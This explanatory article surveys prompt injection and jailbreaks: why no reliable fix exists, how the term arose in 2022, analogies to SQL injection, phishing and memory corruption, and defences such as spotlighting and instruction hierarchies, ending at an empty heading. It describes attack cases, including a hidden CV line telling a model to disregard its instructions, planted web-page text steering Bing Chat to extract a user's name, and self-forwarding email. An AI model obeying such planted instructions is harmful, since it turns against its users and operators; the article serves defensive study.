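# How Security Practice Develops for Prompt Injection and Jailbreaks While No Reliable Fix Exists

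## What prompt injection and jailbreaks are, and why no reliable fix exists

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are attacks on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM continues a starting text, called the prompt, by repeatedly predicting a likely next token (a word or piece of a word) and adding it. The prompt usually begins with a system prompt, in which the application's developer sets out the model's task and rules, followed by the user's request. Many products also give the model tools, which are software functions such as a web search or a mailbox. An LLM that uses tools to take actions, such as sending mail or running code, is called an agent.

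In a prompt injection attack, an LLM treats some of the text it processes as an instruction, against the wishes of the user or developer. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help its developer has trained or configured it to refuse. No known defence reliably stops either. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

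### A CV with a hidden line

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a simple example. A recruitment system instructs an LLM to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements. For each candidate, the software adds the text of the CV after that instruction and sends both to the model. One candidate has added a line telling the system to disregard its instructions and approve the CV for interview, perhaps in white letters on a white page so that a human reader will not notice it. Text extraction discards the colour, so the line reaches the model as ordinary words. If the model acts on it, the candidate has given an instruction to a system that was supposed to receive only information from candidates.

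The model receives the employer's sentence and the candidate's sentence as tokens in a single sequence. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and the word "approve" starts with the same list whether the employer or the candidate wrote it.

Developers do label the parts of a model's input. They use special markers called role tags to show which text comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these tags affect what happens inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a "probe", to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the trace left by the tag itself.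 When they applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, the style of a passage affected the probe's result more than its tag did. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% with their original tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text.

Attacks also succeed more often when this confusion is greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but when they also reworded one type of attack text to remove the imitated style while keeping the argument, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

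### Who attacks, who suffers and who can act

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the user of an application types the malicious instruction. In indirect injection, someone else plants it in content that the system reads for its user, such as a web page, an email or the CV above.

| | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The application's user | An outsider who writes something the system later reads | The model's user |
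| Who suffers | The application's developer, and anyone whose data the application can reach | The user, or the organisation that runs the system | People whom the forbidden help is used to hurt; the model's developer, in reputation |
| Who can act | The application's developer | The application's developer, by limiting what the agent reads and does; the model's developer, by training; the user, by granting less access | Mainly the model's developer |

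Direct injection and jailbreaking are the hardest to tell apart because the attacker is the user in both cases. The difference is whose rule the attacker gets round. Willison (2024), the programmer who popularised the term prompt injection, complained that people kept using it for jailbreaks. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that combines a developer's trusted text with untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model.

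Organizations still define "prompt injection" differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for attacks by a third party, which is the indirect case. Pillar Security, a vendor, points out that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. It adds that product pages offering "prompt injection protection" often don't specify which attacks the protection covers. A filter built to catch users asking for forbidden help does little for a company worried about hostile email.

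### Why SQL injection has a complete fix

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that looks very similar and that developers know how to prevent. SQL is the language in which applications query databases. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* shows the flaw in a program that looks up a customer's balance. The unsafe version builds its query by joining strings. With quotation marks supplied around the name, it amounts to this:

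```
"SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '" + customerName + "'"
```

Someone who enters `tom` gets Tom's balance. Someone who enters `tom' or '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early, and the database receives a different question:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

One always equals one, so the condition is true of every row and the query returns everybody's balance. The safe version, a parameterised query, puts a placeholder where the name should go:

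```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The developer defines this statement first and passes in the name separately, so nothing in the name can change the query's structure (one column from one table, with one comparison). Given the same hostile input, the database searches for a customer whose name is the entire string, including the quotation marks, and finds nobody.

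The developer does not need to recognise an attack, or to have imagined it, for this to work. Where developers use placeholders, the separation holds for every possible input. But a placeholder can stand only for a value, not for a table name, a column name or the sort order. For those, OWASP advises developers to let their own code choose from a fixed list. Developers can also neglect to use placeholders, as many did for years.

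### Why natural language offers no such boundary

A prompt has no equivalent of the question mark. The recruitment firm can put the CV between markers and tell the model that everything between them is data, and David C lists this as one of the techniques that make injection harder. But the markers and the warning are also tokens in the same sequence, so they change which outputs are likely without making any output impossible.

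*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) traces the difference between SQL injection and prompt injection to grammar. SQL has a formal grammar, so a parser can tell code from data. English has no grammar that would let a parser do the same. If an email says "Please send the references to the hiring manager", that sentence is information to include if the user wants a summary, but a task to carry out if the user has asked the assistant to deal with the email. A model that ignored every instruction in the material it reads would fail at much of what people want from an assistant.

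Researchers have tried to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025), one such attempt, uses a test that draws on 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The experimenter inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. Summarising earlier measurements of this kind, Narisetty and colleagues conclude that current models keep no usable separation, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably produces one.

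There are also mathematical results, and their conditions need some care. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, imagine an ideal observer who sees only the numbers by which a model represents a piece of text and has to guess whether its source is trusted or untrusted. If both are equally likely, the lowest error rate the observer can reach is

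error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie in the model's representation. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, for example, the observer still gets one guess in a hundred wrong. Only complete separation brings the error to zero. For the initial word representations an overlap is certain, because words like "you" and "write" occur in instructions and data alike. For the deeper layers, where the model has taken context into account, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. Their theorem also leaves out designs that enforce the separation by construction, such as separate processing of trusted and untrusted text, or an outside program that decides which actions to authorise.

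*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) examines wrappers, which are filters that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. It proves, with a proof checked in the verification language Lean, that no wrapper can do all three of the following: treat similar prompts similarly, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every output safe. The proof gives every prompt a danger score and counts the prompt as safe if its score is below some threshold. The wrapper leaves every prompt below the threshold unchanged. Because it must treat similar prompts similarly, it also leaves unchanged some prompt exactly at the threshold, and that prompt gets through. If danger rises steeply enough beyond the threshold, a whole region of unsafe prompts gets through as well. The result has limited practical reach, because a filter that simply blocks suspicious prompts can treat two similar prompts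 very differently. Bhatt and colleagues say that such filters, along with training and changes of architecture, fall outside the result.

Jailbreaks would still be possible even if a model could perfectly separate instructions from data. A chatbot's user is entitled to give it instructions, so the model must judge whether to comply with each one. It has learned a tendency to refuse certain requests from examples, but the same request can arrive in another language, in an encoding or with meaningless text attached. Pant and colleagues argue that no finite amount of training can guarantee consistent behaviour across an unlimited set of such variants.

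### Attack success rate

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal in a given test. One model can have several quite different rates. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, its published account of the model's tests, describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, or 0.56%. Those successes were spread over 13 scenarios, so a persistent attacker got through in about a third of them. Detectors that inspect incoming text reduced these figures to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios. The attacker had practised on the same scenarios against older models, which real attackers can seldom do.

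Repetition matters for the same reason. If every attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. The formula then gives about 3% for 15 attempts, and the measured figure was 2.0%. But the formula can also be badly wrong. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, where the formula predicts near certainty. Evidently, attacks kept failing in some scenarios however often they were repeated, which cannot be seen from a single-attempt rate.

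### What "unsolved" means

Prompt injection and jailbreaks are unsolved in the sense that no available measure guarantees a model will not be fooled, though defences can lower the chance that an attack succeeds, or the damage if it does. Narisetty and colleagues also distinguish between the lack of a guarantee, which follows from how the models work, and the actual failure rate, which varies and can be low. OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to want a fix, wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, according to Fortune (2025).

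Ordinary code around the model can still guarantee limits on a system's actions. A recruitment system with no access to a mailbox cannot send mail, whatever instructions a CV contains. It may still score the CV wrongly, because the code has to leave scoring to the model. David C concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the residual risk after all such measures may be a poor use for an LLM.

### Whether better training could be enough

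The strongest opposing view starts from the fact that most security works without guarantees. Companies employ customer service staff knowing that some callers will deceive them, so they cap the refunds that any one employee can approve. OpenAI makes this comparison in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) and expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person. It also reports that most known attempts to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations already fail because the model is trained to refuse. If failure rates keep dropping, organisations could come to accept the remaining risk, as they already accept some fraud.

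Recent test results support this view. In the coding test above, Opus 5 failed in 0.56% of attack attempts, compared with 7.03% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios for agents that operate a web browser. The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks that prevention is impossible in the general case, but that the field is getting much better at blocking specific attacks (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*).

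Evidence from the second half of 2026 is mixed on whether the trend will continue. Early in August, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quoted Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying of the company's coding agent that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Later that month, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, described an attack on the same feature by the researcher Johann Rehberger, who put its success rate at 80%. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, notes that Rehberger's samples were small. A commissioned evaluation had found an attack success rate of 0.00% over 72 scenarios, but it did not include Rehberger's attack, so both figures can be correct. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack,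 and warns that a large collection of attacks may be mostly one attack repeated.

How low the attack success rate must be depends on how much harm each successful attack does and how often the system runs. If a poisoned web page hijacks agents on 0.2% of visits, ten thousand visits would result in about twenty hijackings. An employer could tolerate twenty undeserved job interviews, but twenty fraudulent bank transfers would probably be unacceptable.

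## How the name and its analogies shaped the first defences

Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, four months after a company first reported the flaw privately. The name is an analogy to SQL injection, and developers modelled their first defences on their existing protections for databases. When those defences failed, security writers compared prompt injection to phishing, memory corruption attacks, and attacks that trick a program into misusing its privileges. Each comparison implies a different job for the defender and a different idea of how much protection is enough.

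### From a private report to a public name

On 3 May 2022 Preamble, an AI safety start-up in Pittsburgh, emailed OpenAI about a flaw in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI was selling to software developers. When GPT-3 was asked to classify a text, it could follow instructions in the text instead. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May, then kept the matter private until 22 September. As Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* explains, the flaw had no quick fix, so it was still there when other people found it.

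On 13 May, ten days after Preamble's email, a Twitter user called @himbodhisattva asked whether it was possible to do "the equivalent of sql injection" to services built on GPT-3, and used the phrase "prompt-injection attack". Willison, whose own post came four months later, has since credited @himbodhisattva with coining the term.

Riley Goodside, who posted experiments with GPT-3 on Twitter, made the flaw widely known in September. He asked the model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to disregard the request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt. His first public examples also included the first failed defence. He added a warning to his request that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model, and told it to keep translating regardless, but GPT-3 printed the taunt again.

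The next day, 12 September, Willison explained in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) why this was a security problem. Developers were building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed, so any user could take over the product. He proposed the name "prompt injection" and compared the attack to SQL injection. He also showed that an attacker could get the model to reveal the developer's prompt, which a start-up might regard as its main trade secret.

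Real attacks followed within the week. On 15 September a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. Users got it to reveal its instructions, threaten the president and accuse a US senator of being a serial killer. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms, filed the case as a "prompt injection" hijacking and included Willison's post among its reports.

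In all these cases the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which the user is innocent and someone else has written the instructions, which they called indirect prompt injection. They hid instructions in the comments of a web page and opened it in Microsoft's Edge browser, where the chatbot Bing Chat could read the page from a sidebar. Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but it followed similar text from the page, and usually kept following the planted instructions for the rest of the conversation. In one session it got a user who had asked about the weather to reveal a name, and urged the user to follow a link that could let the attacker collect it.

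Greshake and colleagues also built mock applications to test kinds of products that barely existed yet. In a mock email assistant, a malicious message got the model to forward it to everyone in the user's address book, so the message could spread like a computer worm. In a chat application with long-term memory, the model saved part of the attack as a note, and reading that note in a later session compromised it again. These tests only demonstrated what could happen, since the mock applications touched no real systems. Some attacks were also fragile. Instructions planted for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot worked much less well inside larger programs. Still, developers could previously suppose that users who attacked a chatbot would mostly embarrass the company that ran it, and the work showed that every user of an assistant that read outside text was a possible victim.

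### What the name made possible

A shared name helps people find each other's work. David C notes that early reports described the flaw as command execution, and anyone searching for that phrase in 2022 would have found decades of material about something else. Preamble adopted Willison's term when it published its account ten days after his post. The term had already reached a wider audience by 16 September, when Hackaday (2022), a site for hardware and software hobbyists, used it to explain the attack and made the same SQL comparison.

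The name also became a heading in incident catalogues, a product category for vendors and a subject for teachers. In December 2025, David C wrote that many, though not all, courses for developers building AI systems included a module on prompt injection.

The content of such a module was less clear. At an online seminar in May 2023, a participant asked Willison how to build a community that would spread defences. He replied that he could write a tutorial on exactly how to defeat SQL injection, but that spreading best practice is much harder when nobody knows what it is. For the moment, he said, the main task was to make people aware of the problem. More than two years later, in *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) still found it "frustratingly difficult" to explain the risk to developers.

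### What the confusion with jailbreaking cost

People soon used the new name for jailbreaks as well. Even Greshake and colleagues describe prompt injection partly as a way for malicious users to get round content restrictions, which is jailbreaking. The NCSC's 2023 guidance defined prompt injection as user input designed to make a model behave in an unintended way, and gave offensive content as its first example. Under that definition the attacker is the user, although Greshake and colleagues had described attacks by outsiders that February.

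Specialists were no clearer about how prompt injection relates to jailbreaking. Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a large public competition in attacking language models. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), he admitted that he had wrongly treated jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. He had found no agreed definitions when he wrote the competition's paper, and changed his mind only after an online discussion involving Goodside, Willison and Greshake. Others reverse the relationship. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) presents prompt injection as one way of jailbreaking.

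Prompt injection and jailbreaking call for different tests. In an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, Willison said people often confuse moderation, which stops a model from producing objectionable text, with security, which stops an attacker from using the model to leak data or trigger tools. An email assistant that forwards a user's inbox to a stranger can still pass every test for objectionable text. A company that thinks of injection as a kind of jailbreak may run only those tests and conclude that its assistant is safe.

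### SQL injection: look for a structural fix

In the post that named prompt injection, Willison also said he hoped OpenAI would offer a parameterised prompt, modelled on parameterised queries, with the developer's instructions in one field and the untrusted text in another. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had separate "instruction" and "input" fields. Attacks in the input field still worked, because the fields were separate only in the interface and the model processed both in the same way. In April 2023 Willison added a note to the post saying that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current models.

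Preamble's co-founder Jonathan Cefalu wanted the model itself to separate instructions from data. In the comments on a post by Schneier (2022), he promoted the phrase "Harvard Architecture Language Model". A computer with a Harvard architecture keeps instructions and data in separate memories, so it cannot run data by accident. The phrase described a goal that no existing model met.

Other early defences copied older and weaker ways of protecting databases. Before placeholders became standard, many programmers relied on escaping, which meant marking each quotation mark in a user's input so that the database would read it as text. Goodside proposed a similar defence for prompts that put the untrusted text inside a quoted string in a fixed format. Another programmer, Brian Mastenbrook, soon got round it with text that imitated the end of one translation and the beginning of another. GPT-3 only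 continued what looked like a plausible pattern, whereas a database parser would have applied the quoting rule strictly.

Several people suggested using a second prompt to detect attacks. Marco Buono wrote an attack that included an instruction for the detector to report that nothing had happened, and the detector did so.

The comparison with databases also set the standard for judging these attempts. Four days after the naming post, Willison (2022) argued in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that a protection against SQL injection that worked in 99% of cases would fail as soon as someone found the remaining 1%. He applied the same test to prompts and added that, unlike with databases, a new version of a model may interpret a prompt differently, so developers have to recheck their defences after every upgrade. He also quoted the programmer known as glyph, who thought the search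 for an equivalent fix was mistaken because a prompt has no formal syntax to correct.

SQL injection attacks continued long after a fix was available. Malwarebytes dates the first documented exploit to 1998 and credits it to the researcher Jeff Forristal. Java's standard database interface already offered placeholders by then, yet David C puts the peak of the attacks around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few were protected. He attributes the decline to a decade of break-ins and data leaks, which led to better defaults and approaches. He says websites now rarely have the flaw, but Malwarebytes points out that such attacks still occur 27 years on.

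Programmers took more than a decade to widely adopt the fix for SQL injection after it became available. Vulnerable queries became much less common only when programmers' tools produced safe ones by default. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, so it is optimistic to expect the same timetable. David C fears that companies will build LLMs into most applications and that a wave of breaches will follow, as happened with SQL injection.

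One lesson from SQL injection still applies to prompt injection. Narisetty and colleagues compare SQL injection with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. Both problems receded because developers restricted what input could do, whatever it contained, and not because they got better at recognising malicious input. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that developers should similarly restrict an agent's actions, since they cannot enforce such a restriction inside the model. Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ likewise says in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* that developers can still learn from the defence against SQL injection.

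### Why the NCSC turned against the comparison

The NCSC's early comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection was milder than the press coverage of it. In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* (30 August 2023), David C cited SQL injection as a classical attack that the technical community understood and knew how to solve. He warned that prompt injection might be inherent to LLMs. In his example, an attacker sends a bank customer a payment request with instructions hidden in the reference field. When the customer later asks the bank's assistant whether they are spending more this month, the assistant reads the transaction and sends money to the attacker.

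ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* made this comparison much closer. Malwarebytes later attributed the phrase "SQL injection of the future" to the NCSC, although David C's post does not contain it. Readers could still conclude that prompt injection was an early version of a familiar problem.

By 8 December 2025 David C was calling the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. In conversations with other security professionals, he had noticed that many with experience of web applications wrongly assumed that prompt injection worked the same way. Someone who believes this will expect a similar fix, and may buy a product that promises one or build a system that is safe only if the fix arrives. The 2023 post had already said that there were no sure mitigations and that organisations should be content with the worst thing an application could do.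 In 2025 he added a criticism of this specific misconception and, to replace it, described an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy".

### The confused deputy: cut the privileges

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own privileges on behalf of someone with fewer. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, after a case at the computer company Tymshare. Customers there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory that held the company's billing records. When a customer chose the billing file for the output, the compiler overwrote it without checking whose authority it was using, even though the customer had no right to change that file.

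Hardy's remedy was to pass the authority along with the request. A customer must hand over a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it, so they cannot request a file they have no right to use. Mainstream operating systems did not adopt this design as a whole, but web developers later used a narrower version of it to solve a similar problem. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page gets a visitor's browser to send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in, such as a bank. The attack declined as web frameworks began adding a secret token to each form by default, which a malicious page could not supply. From 2020, browsers also began to withhold login cookies from most cross-site requests.

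For an LLM, this precedent shifts attention from the model's input to its privileges. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker can make the model use any tool connected to it, and to consider the worst the attacker could do with direct access to that tool. He repeats a rule that emerged from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant that reads email from strangers should have no tool that its owner would refuse to give a stranger.

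The word "inherently" marks where the precedent stops applying. Tymshare's programmers could have fixed their compiler by making it check the customer's rights, but an LLM cannot make that check reliably, so defenders can only limit the damage.

Cutting privileges has limits too. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give false summaries, and designed attacks that would hide particular sources from the user. A search assistant needs no special privileges to do either, since summarising is its job. Jailbreaks don't fit the analogy at all, because a user who extracts forbidden advice from a chatbot isn't using anyone else's authority. Taking away the chatbot's tools would not stop it from giving the advice.

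### Phishing: manage the risk indefinitely

Kellogg (2024), in *Application Phishing*, objected to the name "prompt injection" because everyone he had talked to about it immediately thought of SQL injection. Experienced people worked out that the remedies for SQL injection did not apply, but he thought beginners might not. He considered phishing a better comparison because the attacker persuades the model in language that looks just like valid input. He pointed out that nobody calls phishing "email injection", even though the attacker does put words into an email.

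Phishing dates from the mid-1990s, when attackers posed as staff of the internet provider AOL to obtain customers' passwords, and it continues today. Organisations filter email, train employees, ask for a second approval on large payments and investigate the cases that get through, but they accept that some employee will eventually click. Every one of these measures fails the 99% standard, yet companies keep using email because the losses are bearable. In 2023, David C similarly suggested that people who test LLM applications might need techniques closer to social engineering, the manipulation of people, than to conventional software testing.

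Security keys almost completely prevent one form of phishing, the theft of logins through fake pages. A key is a small device that proves a user's identity only to the website where the user registered it, so it gives a fake page nothing that works on the real site, even if the user is fooled. Google required its staff to use such keys from early 2017 and said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since lost a work account to phishing. So even the phishing precedent gives some support to placing limits outside the person or model that an attacker is trying to fool.

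In October 2025 OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that people should learn to use AI agents responsibly, as they had with computer viruses in the early 2000s. Willison doubted that the average user ever learned to avoid viruses. He thought the fight against them had gone much better on mobile phones, whose operating systems tightly restrict what software can do.

A model also differs from an employee in ways that help the attacker. An email that deceives one member of staff may not deceive the next, whereas every copy of a model shares the same weaknesses. An attacker can often rehearse against the same model in private. An employee who doubts a payment can phone a colleague. Employees also know they will face consequences for misusing a customer's account, as Willison pointed out when Stuckey wrote that users should eventually be able to trust ChatGPT's agent like a competent,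 security-aware colleague. However, a company that runs the model for all its users can watch for a new attack and block it everywhere at once, which no employer can do with the judgement of its staff.

### Memory corruption: harden what exists and build something safer

The buffer overflow is the oldest of the precedents and has the longest record of partial defences. Conventional computers keep programs and data in the same memory. Clive Robinson, a reader who commented on Schneier's 2022 post, saw this as the root of the problem, because nothing in the memory itself shows where instructions end and data begins. In a buffer overflow, a program sets aside a fixed space for input and fails to check the input's length. Input that is too long spills into the neighbouring memory, where it can overwrite the address that determines what the processor runs next. An attacker who chooses the input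 carefully can take over the machine.

The Morris worm spread through a flaw of this kind in 1988, and a widely read 1996 tutorial, *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit*, taught the technique to many attackers. Defenders could not rewrite all existing software, so they added protections that made attacks harder but did not stop them. Processors and operating systems began to mark data as non-executable, and Microsoft brought this protection to Windows XP in 2004. Attackers responded by combining pieces of code that the program already contained. Operating systems then placed code at unpredictable addresses, and attackers looked for ways to discover them.

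A more lasting reduction came from languages such as Rust, which rule out most of these errors by design. Google reports that memory errors fell from 76% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as its engineers wrote more new code in such languages and left most of the old code in place.

This history suggests that a probabilistic defence can be useful. David C cites Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, a processor feature that labels regions of memory, as a mitigation that enforces separation at the root. The labels have only sixteen possible values, so a stray access has roughly a one-in-sixteen chance of carrying the right one. The feature therefore catches about 94% of stray accesses, and Willison considers even 99% a failing grade. It is still useful because a failed attempt usually crashes the program and alerts the defender, and an attacker often needs several steps to succeed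 in a row.

Developers who harden a model against injection can make a similar case, but only if failed attempts take considerable time or money or are likely to be noticed. Often neither is true, because a model that ignores a malicious email carries on with its task and the attacker can send another. David C therefore recommends logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

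The memory-corruption precedent also depends on engineers having known how to build a safer foundation. Languages that check memory bounds existed long before the Morris worm, but adoption was slow because switching was expensive and programmers feared their code would run slower. LLMs have no such alternative yet, since designs such as ASIDE are still research. A company that follows the memory-corruption model today commits itself to years of hardening without knowing whether a safer design will become available.

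## Defences that make the model harder to fool

Model-level defences are meant to make the model ignore malicious instructions, or to catch them before the model acts on them. Some change the text the model receives, some train the model further, and others add a second model as a guard. Their developers usually reported low attack success rates, but later tests contradicted most of those figures. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

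### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting alters outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the developer's instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions that they tested at Microsoft. Suppose an assistant has to summarise an email that reads "Lunch is at one. Please bring cake." Depending on the version, the model receives one of these:

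```
Delimiting:   <<Lunch is at one. Please bring cake.>>
Datamarking:  Lunch^is^at^one.^Please^bring^cake.
Encoding:     THVuY2ggaXMgYXQgb25lLiBQbGVhc2UgYnJpbmcgY2FrZS4=
```

In each case the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Delimiting marks only the two ends of the email. Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so a phrase from the middle carries the mark too. Encoding rewrites the email in base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits, which capable models can read directly. The model should produce the same summary each time, and should report the request for cake without ordering one.

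Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. The attack worked more than half the time on an unprotected GPT-3.5 Turbo. A warning in the system prompt barely helped, and delimiters cut the success rate by about half. When the model was summarising, datamarking cut the rate to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. The test was lenient because an attack counted as successful only if the model abandoned its task, so a reply that summarised the document and also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack.

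Datamarking did not lower the model's scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding sharply lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores but left GPT-4's mostly intact, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

An attacker who knows the delimiters can type them, and simple datamarking doesn't mark text that has no spaces. Hines and colleagues therefore suggest generating a new random marker for every request and placing it at random points in the text. With 30 symbols to choose from, a five-character marker has 30^5, or about 24 million, possible values. This makes the marker hard to guess, but the model may still follow an instruction that carries it. Hines and colleagues compare spotlighting to old telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as the conversation but at other frequencies. This prevented accidental interference, but people could still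 make free calls by deliberately playing the tones.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of spotlighting in which Google inserts a special token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. Google's experiments suggested that this works mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases. If so, the protection depends on the attacker's wording, and Google expects it to be weak in some languages.

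### Repeating the user's request

The sandwich defence puts the trusted instruction both before and after the untrusted text, so the last instruction the model reads comes from the developer or user. This adds only a few tokens. Schulhoff's *Sandwich Defense* explains the technique for beginners, and Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching* recommends that developers use it together with random markers.

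Much of the evidence on defences for agents comes from *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated set of workplaces with 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this benchmark and found that repeating the user's request to GPT-4o lowered the average attack success rate from 16% to 9%. It also slightly raised the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking. But against the most effective of the four attacks tested, the success rate fell only from 51% to 29%. Repetition puts more weight on the user's task, which is little help if the planted text presents the attacker's action as a necessary step in that task.

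The effect on ordinary work varies. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) reports that sandwiching lowered GPT-4's summarisation score from 0.38 to 0.24 when no attack was present.

### Training an order of priority

Marking and repetition leave the model unchanged. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, instead trained an OpenAI model to rank its sources of text. The system prompt comes first, then the user, then the model's own earlier output, and finally tool results such as web pages and emails. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones. A car dealer's chatbot should therefore switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but ignore or refuse an instruction to sell a car for one dollar.

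The training data included examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, an LLM split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, and the researchers placed the parts at different ranks. The model had to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, it had to respond as if it had not seen the lower-ranked instruction. The researchers also trained another LLM to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it for misleading the model. They treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore, which is simpler than real use.

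The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 63% more robust, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system prompt. Robustness to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, although the training data contained none. Explaining the ranking in the system prompt helped far less. The main drawback was that the model refused harmless requests more often when they resembled attacks, including simple questions about its system prompt. Wallace and colleagues expected more data to fix this, but conceded that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

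*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises serious violations more heavily during training. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), correct labelling matters more now that providers train their models to follow such rankings, because these models give more influence to any text with a high rank. For example, if an application copies a web page into the system prompt, the page's text gets the same rank as the developer's instructions.

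### Training on attacks

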